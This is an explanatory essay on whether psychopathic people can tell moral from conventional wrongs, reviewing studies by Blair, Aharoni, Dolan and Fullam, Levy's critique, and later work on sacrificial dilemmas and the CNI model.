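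In 1997 Blair reported that children with psychopathic tendencies also had trouble separating moral from conventional wrongs. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* states that men and boys with callous and unemotional traits, meaning little guilt and little concern for others, fail to separate them "under modified rule conditions", that is, when an authority such as a teacher allows the act. They then treat the moral and the conventional act as equally forbidden.

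The children matter to Blair's argument because his theory is about development. If the deficit begins with how a child reacts to other people's tears, it should be visible long before anyone has a criminal record. The children also weren't hoping for release from a secure hospital, which could have influenced the adults' answers. But a boy who is often in trouble may have his own reasons to give an adult stern answers about school rules.

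Studies of difficult children have not all found the same pattern. In 1982, Nucci and Herman found that children with behavioural disorders judged particular moral violations to be less wrong than other children did. These children condemned too little, which is nearly the opposite of the problem Blair found in psychopathic men, who condemned too much.

### All convention, or all moral?

The psychopathic men said that even talking in class was wrong regardless of authority, yet they became famous for thinking that even hitting is just against the rules. This is partly because the reasons they gave support that description. A man who says hitting is bad because "it's against the rules" is giving the kind of reason that other people give for not talking in class. According to a reading that Levy describes, and that many philosophers and psychologists have adopted, psychopathic people don't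 see suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say, because they don't empathise with victims. On this reading, they have no more reason to avoid hurting someone than to avoid parking on a double yellow line, the British marking for "no parking".

Some philosophers argue from this reading that if psychopathic people do not understand what is special about moral demands, it is unfair to blame them for ignoring those demands. Some extend the argument to ordinary conventions, which often have moral backing. Jumping a queue, for example, is unfair to the people waiting in it. These philosophers argue that someone blind to that moral backing would deserve only the mild blame that goes with breaking a trivial convention, such as a rule of fashion.

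The answers about authority support the opposite reading. Levy notes that, taken at face value, they might show that psychopathic people regard all norms as moral. Such a person would take a dress code as seriously as a prohibition on violence and think that no headmaster could relax it.

Neither reading fits both sets of answers. Someone who thought hitting was wrong only because of a rule should say that it becomes fine when the rule is removed. Someone who thought all rules were sacred should care a good deal about keeping them, and nothing in these men's lives suggests that they did. Finlay likewise argues that psychopathic people cite the rules but give them no weight in deciding what to do, and he concludes that they are deferring to other people's standards rather than expressing their own.

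If so, "it's against the rules" may be psychopathic people's guess at what a respectable person would say. Finlay asks why they guess badly. Someone who understood other people's feelings without sharing them should be able to work out that most people object to hitting because it hurts, and say so. Finlay therefore thinks psychopathic people have trouble understanding emotions as well as feeling them.

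That explanation looks too strong now. Psychopathic people have only a little more difficulty reading others on average, and it takes very little insight to know that being hit hurts. They may know about the pain but not think of it as the obvious thing to mention. This would fit the evidence that they often fail to attend to other people's distress when nothing directs them to it. The reasons they give would then show what comes to mind first, and not necessarily everything they know.

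Scientists' summaries of the finding have also added to the confusion. Blair concluded, in a line Sackris quotes, that psychopaths are "significantly more likely to fail to make the moral/conventional distinction", which is accurate but leaves out which way they fail. Later papers repeat the formula. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) mention a deficit in telling violations of other people's welfare, such as hitting a classmate, from violations of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to class. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, write that psychopaths generally fail to distinguish the two, although they go on to argue that psychopaths understand right and wrong normally. A reader who knows that psychopathic people are callous will naturally but wrongly assume that they treat moral wrongs as merely conventional.

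The finding then spread widely in philosophy. Sackris names Prinz, Kumar, Haidt and Nichols among those who have taken Blair's work to show that psychopaths can't make moral judgments. Jalava and Griffiths argue in *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017) that a careful analysis of the studies does not support the idea that psychopaths are significantly impaired in this way. Their criticism is broader than the direction of one result, but the direction of Blair's result illustrates it well. The men he interviewed insisted that assault was wrong even with permission, and then said the same about chatting. That is a much less striking example of moral blindness than treating assault as a breach of etiquette would be.

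### Were the offenders trying to make a good impression?

Blair noticed that the result was odd and offered an explanation. His participants were locked up and, as Levy recounts, had an incentive to seem reformed, because that might improve their chances of release. A man in this position might therefore insist that every rule must be respected, whatever anyone says.

If the psychopathic men were trying to look good, Blair's theory has to explain why only they treated every rule as fixed. The comparison group were also offenders who presumably wanted to go home, but they agreed that pupils could talk if the teacher let them. Blair can say that they understood the difference between the two kinds of rule, so they knew this admission would not make them look dangerous. On this account, the psychopathic men did not know which rules they could safely relax, so they relaxed none.

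The other possibility is that they knew the difference between moral and conventional wrongs. Lying and manipulation are items on the PCL-R, so a group of high scorers probably contains more people who will say whatever seems useful. Such men might have known that talking in class is wrong only by convention and still decided that the strictest answer was the safest. They would then have had the same moral knowledge as the comparison group but a stronger wish to impress.

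Blair's experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. All the participants were locked up, and they lost nothing by giving strict answers. They could call any number of acts wrong regardless of permission, and no condition gave them less to gain from seeming reformed. The idea that the men were trying to make a good impression was an interpretation of answers Blair had already collected, and testing it would have required a different design.

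This explanation also weakens the evidence it was meant to defend. If the men were saying what they thought would get them released, their answers to the authority question don't reveal what they believed about hitting or talking, and neither reading can rely on them. Their reasons are open to the same doubt, because a man might say "it's against the rules" to show his respect for rules. A better test would keep people from looking good by being strict, for instance by telling them in advance how many of the acts are wrong regardless of the rules, as Aharoni and colleagues later did.

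## Do psychopathic offenders still fail when they cannot fake good answers?

Blair's psychopathic offenders could say, without penalty, that every act would be wrong whatever the teacher allowed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) prevented this in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of transgressions, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to decide which half. Healthy people outside prison did the same task for comparison.

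Psychologists call this a forced-choice format, because participants have to divide the acts between two categories and can't put everything in one.

### Why strictness no longer helps

Suppose the list has 16 acts. The list below is only an illustration, and most of its acts come from other studies of the distinction.

| Wrong whatever the rules say | Wrong only because of a rule or custom |
|---|---|
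| hitting a classmate | talking in class |
| knocking another child over | walking out of a lesson without permission |
| taking another child's bag | a boy wearing a skirt to school |
| smashing the school piano | turning one's back on the teacher |
| keeping the money from a lost wallet | calling a teacher by her first name |
| selling fake concert tickets | wearing pyjamas to work |
| torturing a puppy | wearing swimwear instead of school uniform |
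| telling a malicious lie | driving on the left where everyone drives on the right |

In Blair's version, each act had its own question, so a man who wanted to seem reformed could answer all 16 times that the act would still be wrong even if it were allowed. That answer would be correct for the moral violations but not for the conventional ones.

In the forced-choice version, an offender can label only eight acts as wrong even without a rule. If he uses one of those labels on talking in class, he has to say that a moral violation, perhaps torturing a puppy, is wrong only because of a rule, which won't make a good impression. An offender who wants to impress the experimenter therefore has the same reason as an honest one to sort the acts as well as he can.

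Someone who guesses will pick four of the eight moral acts on average, and so sort 8 of the 16 acts correctly. Each moral act he misses means he has picked a conventional one instead, so his mistakes come in pairs. He has about a 7 per cent chance of sorting at least 12 correctly, and about a half per cent chance of sorting at least 14. Partial knowledge also raises the score. A man who is sure of five moral acts and guesses the other three would average between 11 and 12.

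In Blair's version, a man who calls everything wrong scores 8 out of 16, the same as the average guesser, even if he knows the difference. The forced choice separates them, because he can now score 16 while the guesser still averages 8.

### What a null result in 109 men can rule out

The men's total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but their IQ and some individual facets of psychopathy did. According to Levy, the psychopathic men did as well as the comparison group.

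If high scorers had no idea which acts were moral, their results should have fallen towards chance. If the share of men above the 30-point threshold was the same as among the men Hare tested, a group of 109 prisoners would include about 20 of them. That is twice as many as in Blair's psychopathic group, and enough to make a complete failure hard to miss.

A small deficit is much easier to miss. A study of 109 people has roughly a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, slightly better than an even chance of detecting one of 0.2, and less than one chance in five of detecting one of 0.1. Even if the men's results had shown a correlation of exactly zero, the 95 per cent interval would have run from about −0.19 to 0.19. If the true correlation were −0.19, men two standard deviations above the average psychopathy score would, on average, do about three quarters of a standard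 deviation worse than men two standard deviations below it. So the study is good evidence against a general inability to tell moral from conventional wrongs, but weak evidence against a mild difficulty in doing so.

A test can also produce a null result if it is so easy that nearly everyone does well. That probably didn't happen here, because IQ and some facets predicted the men's performance, which they could not have done if the scores had hardly varied.

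Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that "insufficient data exist to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong". Levy summarises this as the stronger claim that psychopaths have intact moral knowledge. Their conclusion only removes a reason to believe in a deficit, and their results support it.

### Does sorting correctly amount to moral knowledge?

Levy accepts that the prisoners can sort the acts, but denies that this shows moral knowledge. He objects mainly that the new format changed the question. Blair asked his subjects whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong without the rule, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues, as Levy describes their task, asked which acts normal people would think wrong without the rule. An anthropologist can predict which foods a village will condemn as unclean without believing that any food is unclean. Similarly, a psychopathic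 prisoner might know how other people use the word "wrong" without believing that anything is wrong. Knowing something requires believing it, so such a man would have no moral knowledge, however well he sorted the acts.

Philosophers who deny that psychopaths make real moral judgments usually argue from psychopaths' lack of moral motivation. Levy thinks instead that psychopathic people don't believe the moral claims they repeat, and his argument doesn't depend on any link between judgment and motivation. He predicts that if they are asked the right questions and have nothing to gain, they will deny that some moral rules are binding on them.

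This objection is strong against anyone who infers full moral knowledge from the 2012 results, but much weaker against the conclusion that Aharoni and his colleagues drew. They were testing the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other wrongs. An anthropologist who can sort foods she has never seen into clean and unclean has grasped the village's distinction, whatever she thinks of it. The men Blair tested may also have been guessing at other people's opinions, if they were trying to seem reformed.

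What the anthropologist's success shows also depends on how she sorts the acts. She might have memorised a list or worked out the principle behind it. The principle for moral wrongs is fairly simple, because most of them hurt somebody or take something from them. A prisoner who puts selling fake tickets in the left-hand column because the buyers lose their money is using the fact that makes it wrong. He may not care about the buyers, but it would be odd to say that he doesn't understand what is wrong with cheating them. A prisoner who has only noticed that people sound angry when they talk about ticket fraud understands much less. Both could sort the act correctly, so Blair's question about reasons is more useful here.

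Levy also objects that telling the men how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier. A man might rank the eight moral acts above the other eight but think that the top 12 would be wrong whatever the rules said. Asked about each act separately, he would get 12 of the 16 right. If he is told that exactly eight are moral, he can correct this mistake and get all 16 right.

But nobody can work out which acts to choose from the number eight alone. It helps only people who already rank the acts roughly correctly, and the mistake it corrects in the example is excessive strictness. Plenty of sincere, considerate people think pupils should never turn their backs on a teacher, even a very relaxed one, and though they may be too strict, nobody would call them blind to morality.

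A greater worry is that the man could rank the acts by seriousness without understanding that some are wrong in a special way. He would do well, because most of the moral acts in the table are worse than most of the conventional ones. But he would misclassify driving on the wrong side of the road, which breaks a convention but is far more dangerous than taking a bag. Levy similarly suggests that blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour is plausibly a more serious wrong than pinching someone. A list with several serious breaches of convention and several trivial moral wrongs would show whether people were relying on seriousness alone.

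#### Intelligence

Levy also argues that clever men could do well on the sorting exercise by noticing patterns in other people's language, so intelligence can substitute for understanding. He reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers. That would be a correlation of about 0.73, which is close to the correlation between two different IQ tests and surprisingly high for a short exercise. The figure may describe several predictors together. In their summary, Aharoni and his colleagues say only that IQ was among the variables that explained performance.

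Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that psychopathic men were using intelligence as a substitute, because intelligence may help everyone with this kind of task. To show substitution, a study would have to find that intelligence mattered more to their performance than to other people's.

There is good evidence that thinking carefully does help everyone. In *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly*, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) gave American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, three mathematical puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and asked whether various acts would still be wrong if social norms permitted them. More reflective people treated only intrinsically harmful acts, such as fraud and theft, as wrong regardless of norms. Less reflective people also tended to treat harmless breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work, that way. Politics, education,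 age and sensitivity to gut feelings didn't fully explain the difference.

This resembles the mistake that Blair's psychopathic offenders made. Ordinary people who are less inclined to stop and think make it too, and nobody concludes that they have no conscience. Royzman and his co-authors explain it by the demands of the question. To say whether pyjamas would be acceptable at a workplace that welcomed them, people have to set aside what they know about real workplaces, and some are less able or willing. Blair matched his groups for IQ, so a difference in intelligence can't explain his result. But IQ doesn't fully capture the habit of checking a first answer, and impulsivity is an item on the PCL-R. His psychopathic group may have contained more men who said "no, still wrong" without really imagining a teacher who allowed it. That is a guess, but it would explain the result without any special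 deficit in moral understanding.

#### The affective facet

Levy's best evidence is that men with higher scores on the affective facet did worse at sorting. He argues that the men relied on what they knew about other people's language for as long as they could, and that when this was no longer enough, they had to use their own judgment and did badly because they lacked feeling.

A total score can hide the effect of a single facet, so it would be unfair to dismiss the finding because the total score showed no effect.

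But it is not a strong finding. In a group of 109, a correlation as small as 0.19 can be statistically significant, though it accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. Aharoni and his colleagues also tested four facets. At the usual threshold, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one of four unrelated measures will look significant by accident, so the result needs independent confirmation. A study of teenagers, which Levy also cites, gave researchers a chance to confirm it.

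### Teenagers with less reason to pretend

Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, interviewed 115 boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. Their average age was 16 and their average IQ was 86. All met the criteria for conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking in young people. Trained researchers scored them on the youth version of Hare's checklist: 45 boys scored high (above 24 points), 31 middling and 39 low. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for psychopathy in young people, so many of the high scorers may have been well short of the extreme.

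The boys heard the same eight stories Blair used and answered the same kinds of questions, with no forced choice. But the interviewer didn't know their psychopathy scores, and the staff who looked after them couldn't see their answers. If the boys believed this, they had much less to gain from seeming reformed than Blair's men did.

Unlike Blair's men, the high scorers distinguished moral from conventional wrongs as well as the others did when asked whether the acts were all right under the normal rules. They tended to find both kinds more acceptable than the low scorers did, and they thought the conventional ones less serious. Nucci and Herman's difficult children had also condemned too little. Such lenient answers give some support to Levy's prediction that psychopathic people with nothing to gain would deny that some moral rules bind them. However, the high-scoring boys were also more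 lenient about talking in class, so they may have been casual about rules of every sort.

When the stories included a teacher who allowed the act, the high scorers distinguished the two kinds of wrong less clearly than the middle group did. If the effect increased gradually with psychopathy, the gap should be largest between the highest and lowest scorers, but Dolan and Fullam mention only the gap with the middle group in their summary. They conclude that their results only partly replicate earlier ones.

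The weaker distinction is also hard to interpret. Each boy judged whether four moral and four conventional acts would still be wrong if they were permitted. A score based on the difference between the two totals would be zero for a boy who said that all eight would still be wrong, and also for a boy who said that all eight would be fine. The first boy is too strict about conventions, while the second has no objection to hitting people with permission. Blair's men were closer to the first. The boys who found everything more acceptable under the normal rules may have been closer to the second, in which case the two studies would show opposite errors.

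Dolan and Fullam expected the affective facet to be most closely related to poor performance. They found no significant relationship between the two, according to Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) in *When sentimental rules collide*. So the affective facet predicted worse performance in the study of men but not in Dolan and Fullam's study of boys. The studies used different tasks and age groups, and neither sample was large enough to detect a weak effect reliably. A weak effect is still possible, but there is little evidence for it.

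Blair's later studies of children are also inconsistent. Dolan and Fullam report that children with psychopathic tendencies mentioned the victim's welfare as often as other children in a 1997 study, but less often in a larger 2001 study. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which Blair found that such children distinguished moral from conventional acts on all the usual questions and cited harm about as often as others, although they reacted much less to other people's distress. If that result is right, children can learn to tell moral from conventional wrongs, and give the normal reasons, even if their response to other people's suffering is severely reduced.

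More recent work on juvenile offenders also suggests that they can tell the two kinds of wrong apart. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals*, an article by Sharlene Fernandes and Eyal Aharoni for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a study in which young offenders with psychopathic traits correctly identified which acts broke moral rules and which broke social ones. They rated the moral violations as less serious than other adolescents did. Fernandes and Aharoni take this to suggest that the offenders lack a full understanding of moral situations, but it could equally mean that they understood and cared less. The other adolescents were neither delinquent nor psychopathic, so the difference may come from delinquency rather than psychopathy.

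### Knowing what society condemns and condemning it oneself

Levy's anthropologist has opinions about what the villagers condemn and separate opinions about what she condemns herself. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl took up this difference in a 2014 paper, arguing that the traditional task does not distinguish what people personally endorse from what they know about society's standards, so a wrong answer can come from ignorance or from disagreement. They therefore asked about endorsement and knowledge separately.

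A prisoner who thinks it is fine to rob drug dealers may seem not to understand that robbery is morally wrong. If an interviewer asks him whether robbing a dealer would still be wrong without a law against it, he may say no. If the interviewer first asks what most people think, he may say that most people would call it wrong even without a law, which shows that he understands the usual view but rejects it. A second prisoner who gets the question about most people wrong doesn't know the usual view. An interviewer who asks only about the prisoners' own views can't tell these two men apart, and only the second is evidence for the claim that psychopathy damages moral knowledge, meaning the ability to tell which acts count as wrong.

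*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affect only people's understanding of society's standards, they should be related to both groups' answers in the same way. If they affect only people's own standards, they should make no difference to the answers about society. The results suggested that differences in both understanding and personal standards play a role.

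So people with more psychopathic traits may partly misunderstand what others condemn, as well as condemning less themselves. This is the best evidence here against the idea that psychopathic people know the rules perfectly and don't care. But it comes from members of the public judging dilemmas, where even thoughtful people disagree about what society would accept, so it doesn't show that anyone was confused about whether robbery is wrong.

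Other studies have asked offenders only about their own values. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 adult male offenders how strongly they supported five moral domains, including preventing harm, fairness and respect for authority, in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*. SPSP's article reports that imprisoned adults with more psychopathic traits give less support to care and fairness, but not to loyalty, authority or sanctity. Imprisoned adolescents who were callous and lacked empathy rated all five as less important. Fernandes and Aharoni suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may be better at giving the answers people want to hear.

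Levy treats results of this kind as lower scores on "dimensions of moral knowledge", but the questionnaire measures what people care about, and a man can know that hurting people is wrong and give it little weight. We would expect callous men to show weak support for care and fairness, and this does not show whether they can recognise unfairness.

### Does the task measure moral understanding at all?

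All these studies assume that someone who understands morality will sort acts roughly as the psychologists do. Critics have disputed both parts of that assumption: that the features marking a moral wrong in the task occur together, and that people without moral understanding would miss them.

A moral wrong is supposed to be especially serious, wrong whatever an authority says, and wrong because of what it does to somebody. Levy shows that an act can easily have some of these features without the others. Pinching someone hurts but is hardly serious. A boxer who agrees to fight permits his opponent to punch him, so the punches are acceptable even though they hurt. The boxing case shows that the task depends on who gives the permission, since an adult can often waive his own right not to be hit but a teacher can't waive a pupil's.

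Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues made a related point with experiments in 2007. Most earlier studies had asked about children in schools, so this group asked about other kinds of harm. Far more people accepted the whipping of a disobedient sailor on a ship 300 years ago, when it was normal practice, than on a ship today. Similarly, more people accepted rough treatment of soldiers in training when those in command had authorised it. If people judged harmful acts wrong whatever the authorities said, permission should have made little difference to their answers.

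A defender of the task could reply that the participants didn't think they were considering the same harm with and without permission. They may have assumed that ships once depended on harsh discipline to survive a voyage, or that military training saves lives in battle, and so weighed one harm against another. This reply may be right for some participants. But if people's background beliefs determine whether they treat a harm as authority-independent, a prisoner's unusual answer may also come from unusual beliefs about schools, discipline or what a punch does to someone, rather than from a missing moral sense.

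#### Wrongs without victims

The opposite challenge comes from acts that seem to harm nobody but that people condemn regardless of authority. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues studied Brahmins in Orissa, in eastern India. Royzman and colleagues recount in a 2011 paper that people there could regard a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death as immoral, not just as having broken a local custom.

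The reply is that these people did see a victim. Many believed that the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from reaching salvation, one of the worst harms anyone could do to a parent. A widow who wore bright colours soon after her husband's death damaged the reputation of both families. Madden (1992), whose fieldwork Royzman and colleagues cite, tested this interpretation with Hindu priests. Those willing to imagine that the deeds of the living do not affect the souls of the dead tended to say that the acts would no longer be wrong.

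This is quite persuasive about the chicken. An American with the same beliefs about salvation might well give the same answer, and the disagreement between the two would be about souls. But the reply works best with people willing to imagine that their beliefs are false, and only some of the priests were. It also makes the theory difficult to test, because if damage to a reputation and danger to a soul both count as harm, a researcher can find a victim for almost any act that people condemn.

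The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people who were easily disgusted were more likely than others to say that spitting into a napkin at a dinner party would be wrong even if the host allowed it. He proposed that a rule seems moral, and not just conventional, when it forbids something that already upsets people. Hitting upsets us because we sympathise with the victim, and spitting upsets some of us because it is disgusting.

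Nichols's theory matters for psychopathy because it predicts that people without sympathy will treat rules against hurting others as ordinary conventions, while a rule against something that disgusts them might seem fully moral. Royzman and colleagues have challenged it with several studies. In one, beliefs about harm predicted whether students moralised spitting at the table or incest between siblings, and negative feelings did not. For their 2011 paper, they wrote dilemmas in which a brother could save his sister from paralysis or execution only by having sex with her. If stronger feelings produce weightier rules, easily disgusted people should have upheld the taboo and sympathetic people should have chosen to save the sister. Across three studies, participants' views about which choice would have worse consequences predicted their answers better than their feelings did.

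These were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that psychopathic people reason in the same way, but it makes it more plausible that someone could pass the moral/conventional task by thinking about consequences. Turiel himself suggested that a child can imagine the act hadn't happened and ask whether anyone would have been better off. If Paul had not hit Bill, Bill would not be in pain. This takes some knowledge of what hurts people, but sympathy isn't obviously necessary. A callous man with an average understanding of other people could do it, in which case we should expect him to pass in the 2012 study.

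#### Who else would fail?

In the 2014 paper, Royzman and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from the act itself from harm that depends on a custom. Driving on the left is dangerous in the United States but safe in Britain because the local rules differ, whereas torturing a puppy hurts it under any rule. On this view, competent judges should call driving on the left in the United States wrong only by convention, however serious it is, and torturing a puppy wrong everywhere.

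Their reading of earlier work on incest is consistent with this. In studies by Turiel and his colleagues, people condemned harmless sexual contact between adult siblings more severely than abortion, homosexuality or pornography. Yet 53 per cent thought it should be legal in the United States, and 68 per cent thought it should be legal in another country. Even devout Catholic pupils tended not to regard it as wrong in a society that permitted it, whereas nearly everyone regarded rape, killing and theft as wrong anywhere. So strong disapproval isn't enough to make people treat an act as wrong regardless of authority. But if only reflective people reliably reserve that status for harmful acts, as the same paper found, then the task partly measures reflection and isn't a direct measure of anyone's moral sense.

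Some people would fail the test for principled reasons. A believer who holds that God's commands make acts right or wrong thinks that all morality depends on an authority, though not on a teacher. She may say that lying would be permissible if God allowed it, and that working on the Sabbath is wrong whatever her employer says. A cultural relativist might say that hitting children was not wrong in a society that accepted it. Philosophers disagree about whether these people are mistaken, but any mistake would be about the foundations of morality, and both may be kind and conscientious. Researchers who treat authority-independence as the test of moral understanding assume that these theories are false before the experiment begins.

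The philosopher Heidi Maibom argues that people can fail the task without lacking moral understanding, and her point applies to Blair's offenders. A very strict headmistress who thinks no colleague should ever permit talking in class would give some of the same answers as they did, and she may fully understand why hitting is wrong. If the offenders lack something that she has, their answers to the authority question don't show it.

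The task also doesn't directly measure how people respond to distress. The moral and conventional stories differ in how serious the act is, whether it damages property, how often adults punish it and whether somebody suffers. Psychopathic people could pay too little attention to suffering and still sort most of the acts correctly by one of the other differences. A more direct test would keep the act and the rule the same and change only how much the victim suffers, for instance by asking about a shove that leaves one child laughing and another in tears. Someone who judged both shoves the same would be showing a lack of concern for victims, and he couldn't hide it by learning which kinds of act people condemn.

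## Do other tests of moral judgment find a deficit?

Besides using the moral/conventional task, psychologists have asked people with psychopathic traits whether they would kill one person to save five, which reasons they find relevant to a theft, and which values matter to them. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld's (2016) meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined the results of these other tests. It is a good place to start because the individual studies disagree so much.

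Marshall and colleagues' main analysis covered 23 studies with 4,376 participants. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more unusual answers to dilemmas about sacrificing someone (correlation 0.16) and to tests of moral reasoning (0.10). Marshall and colleagues call both correlations statistically significant in their abstract, but in their results they report a p-value of 0.11 for moral reasoning, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

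A correlation of 0.16 accounts for about 2.6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. If 100 people with above-average psychopathy scores and 100 with below-average scores answered the dilemmas, about 55 of the high scorers and 45 of the low scorers would accept more sacrifices than the average person. Someone whose psychopathy score was two standard deviations above average would have only a 63 per cent chance of doing so.

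The true figure may be even smaller. The correlation averaged 0.18 in the 20 published samples but 0.03 in the seven unpublished ones. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a separate check found no publication bias, so the gap is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that there is no effect.

The results also vary far more than chance would produce. Four samples from Kahane and colleagues, each of 190 to 283 people, used the same psychopathy questionnaire but gave correlations of 0.29, 0.22, −0.05 and −0.33. An average describes such varied results poorly.

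### Killing one person to save several

Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one story, you can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch more readily than pushing the man, although one person dies and five survive either way.

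Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice someone utilitarian, because it produces the best total outcome, and the refusal deontological, because it respects a duty not to kill. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues have argued that emotion explains why people treat the two stories differently. Pushing a man to his death feels horrible, and this feeling stops people who might otherwise choose the best total outcome. If psychopathic people feel less horror, they should push more often.

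Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers as evidence of a deficit, which is questionable. A philosopher who thinks we should always save as many lives as possible would also push the man. Her critics would say she was mistaken, but they would hardly say she couldn't tell right from wrong. The dilemmas can show whether psychopathic people disagree with the majority about hard cases, but they are a poor test of moral knowledge because people don't agree on the correct answers.

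The results don't fit Greene's explanation very well either. If psychopathic people lack the horror that stops others from pushing, they should stand out most in "personal" dilemmas, which involve direct physical harm. But the pooled correlation for personal dilemmas was only 0.06, no larger than the 0.09 for "impersonal" ones such as the switch. The pooled correlation was higher (0.26) in studies that reported a single score for both kinds.

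#### Two studies of prisoners

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people, and found that all three groups judged moral dilemmas in much the same way. This is the main evidence for their claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Marshall and colleagues report 32 offenders in the study and a correlation of 0.02 between psychopathy and utilitarian answers. With so few men, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.37, so the study can't rule out a moderately large difference.

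Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, did find a difference. They gave 24 dilemmas to prisoners in Wisconsin and compared 24 men who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 24 who scored 20 or below. The psychopathic men agreed to the proposed action 63 per cent of the time and the others 51 per cent. The figures were 76 and 59 per cent for the impersonal dilemmas, and 54 and 46 per cent for the personal ones, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

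Some of the impersonal stories did not involve saving lives. In one, the question was whether to lie on a tax return to save money. A man who says yes is serving only his own welfare, so the impersonal result may partly reflect tolerance of cheating.

Koenigs and colleagues were mainly interested in anxiety. Some researchers distinguish psychopathic people with little anxiety, who may have an inborn lack of emotion, from those with a lot, whose antisocial behaviour may come from too much emotion. If so, only the less anxious ones should be unusually willing to accept personal harms. The non-psychopathic men accepted 46 per cent of these harms, whether they were anxious or not. The 12 less anxious psychopathic men accepted 58 per cent, which was significantly more, while the 12 more anxious ones accepted 49 per cent, which was not. Low anxiety alone didn't explain the result, because it made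 no difference among the non-psychopathic men.

However, the two groups of psychopathic men didn't differ significantly in the main test. Koenigs and colleagues therefore compared the eight least anxious with the eight most anxious on ten dilemmas about killing one person to save others. The least anxious chose to kill 79 per cent of the time and the most anxious 60 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.01). But the reported statistic matches a calculation that treats the men's 160 answers as coming from 160 different people. Answers from the same man tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The idea that low-anxious psychopaths judge differently is plausible, but it needs testing in a larger study.

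The Cima and Koenigs results are compatible, though writers often present them as contradictory. The correlation in the Koenigs study was 0.33, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.56, which overlaps a good deal with the interval for the Cima study. These were the only two studies in the meta-analysis that gave dilemmas to people whom raters had assessed with the PCL-R. Its evidence on whether clinically assessed psychopaths differ therefore came from 80 men, and the combined correlation of 0.19 was not significant.

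The other studies used questionnaires, and the correlation depended on which one. It averaged 0.30 across four samples with the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and 0.06 across eight with Levenson's scale.

### Norms, consequences and the urge to act

Even if psychopathic people accept more sacrifices, they may not care more about saving lives. *When the killing has been done* (2020) examined how observers judge people who have already killed someone in a dilemma. Observers with more psychopathic traits judged all killings that served some purpose more appropriate, particularly when the killer wanted to save others. But they also expressed more understanding for selfish killings, which a utilitarian would condemn.

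People can give the same answer to the trolley problem for different reasons. One person pushes the man to save five lives, another because he doesn't mind killing, and a third because he can't bear to stand by and do nothing. The social psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model to separate these reasons. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction.

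The model needs dilemmas in four versions. In an example from *Beyond Trolleyology*, you run a hospital where a student volunteer has caught a very contagious virus. A drug would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her, because her immune system is weak. In two versions, you decide whether to give her the drug. In the other two, she will die unless you let her out of quarantine and send her home, which might spread the virus.

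| What the virus does to others | Question | Answer based on consequences | Answer based on norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills children and old people | Give her the drug? | Yes | No |
| Causes severe stomach cramps | Give her the drug? | No | No |
| Causes severe stomach cramps | Send her home? | Yes | Yes |
| Kills children and old people | Send her home? | No | Yes |

Someone who always prefers to do nothing would say no to all four.

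The model treats an answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, a person answers according to the consequences. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability N. If neither settles the matter, she refuses to act with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Her chance of giving the drug when the virus is deadly is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When the virus only causes cramps, the consequences no longer favour giving the drug, so the first C disappears and her chance is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Similar equations cover the other two versions, and researchers choose the values of C, N and I that best fit the answers to all four versions.

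Ann and Ben are imaginary people. Ann has C = 0.25, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5. Ben is lower on all three, with C = 0.10, N = 0.4 and I = 0.44. When the virus is deadly, each has a 40 per cent chance of giving the drug. Ordinary trolley studies only use dilemmas of this kind, so they would find no difference between Ann and Ben. But when the virus causes only cramps, Ann's chance of killing the student is 15 per cent and Ben's is 30 per cent. If Ben cared even less about norms, with N = 0.2, he would give the drug about half the time when the virus is deadly. He would then look more utilitarian than Ann, although he is less sensitive to consequences.

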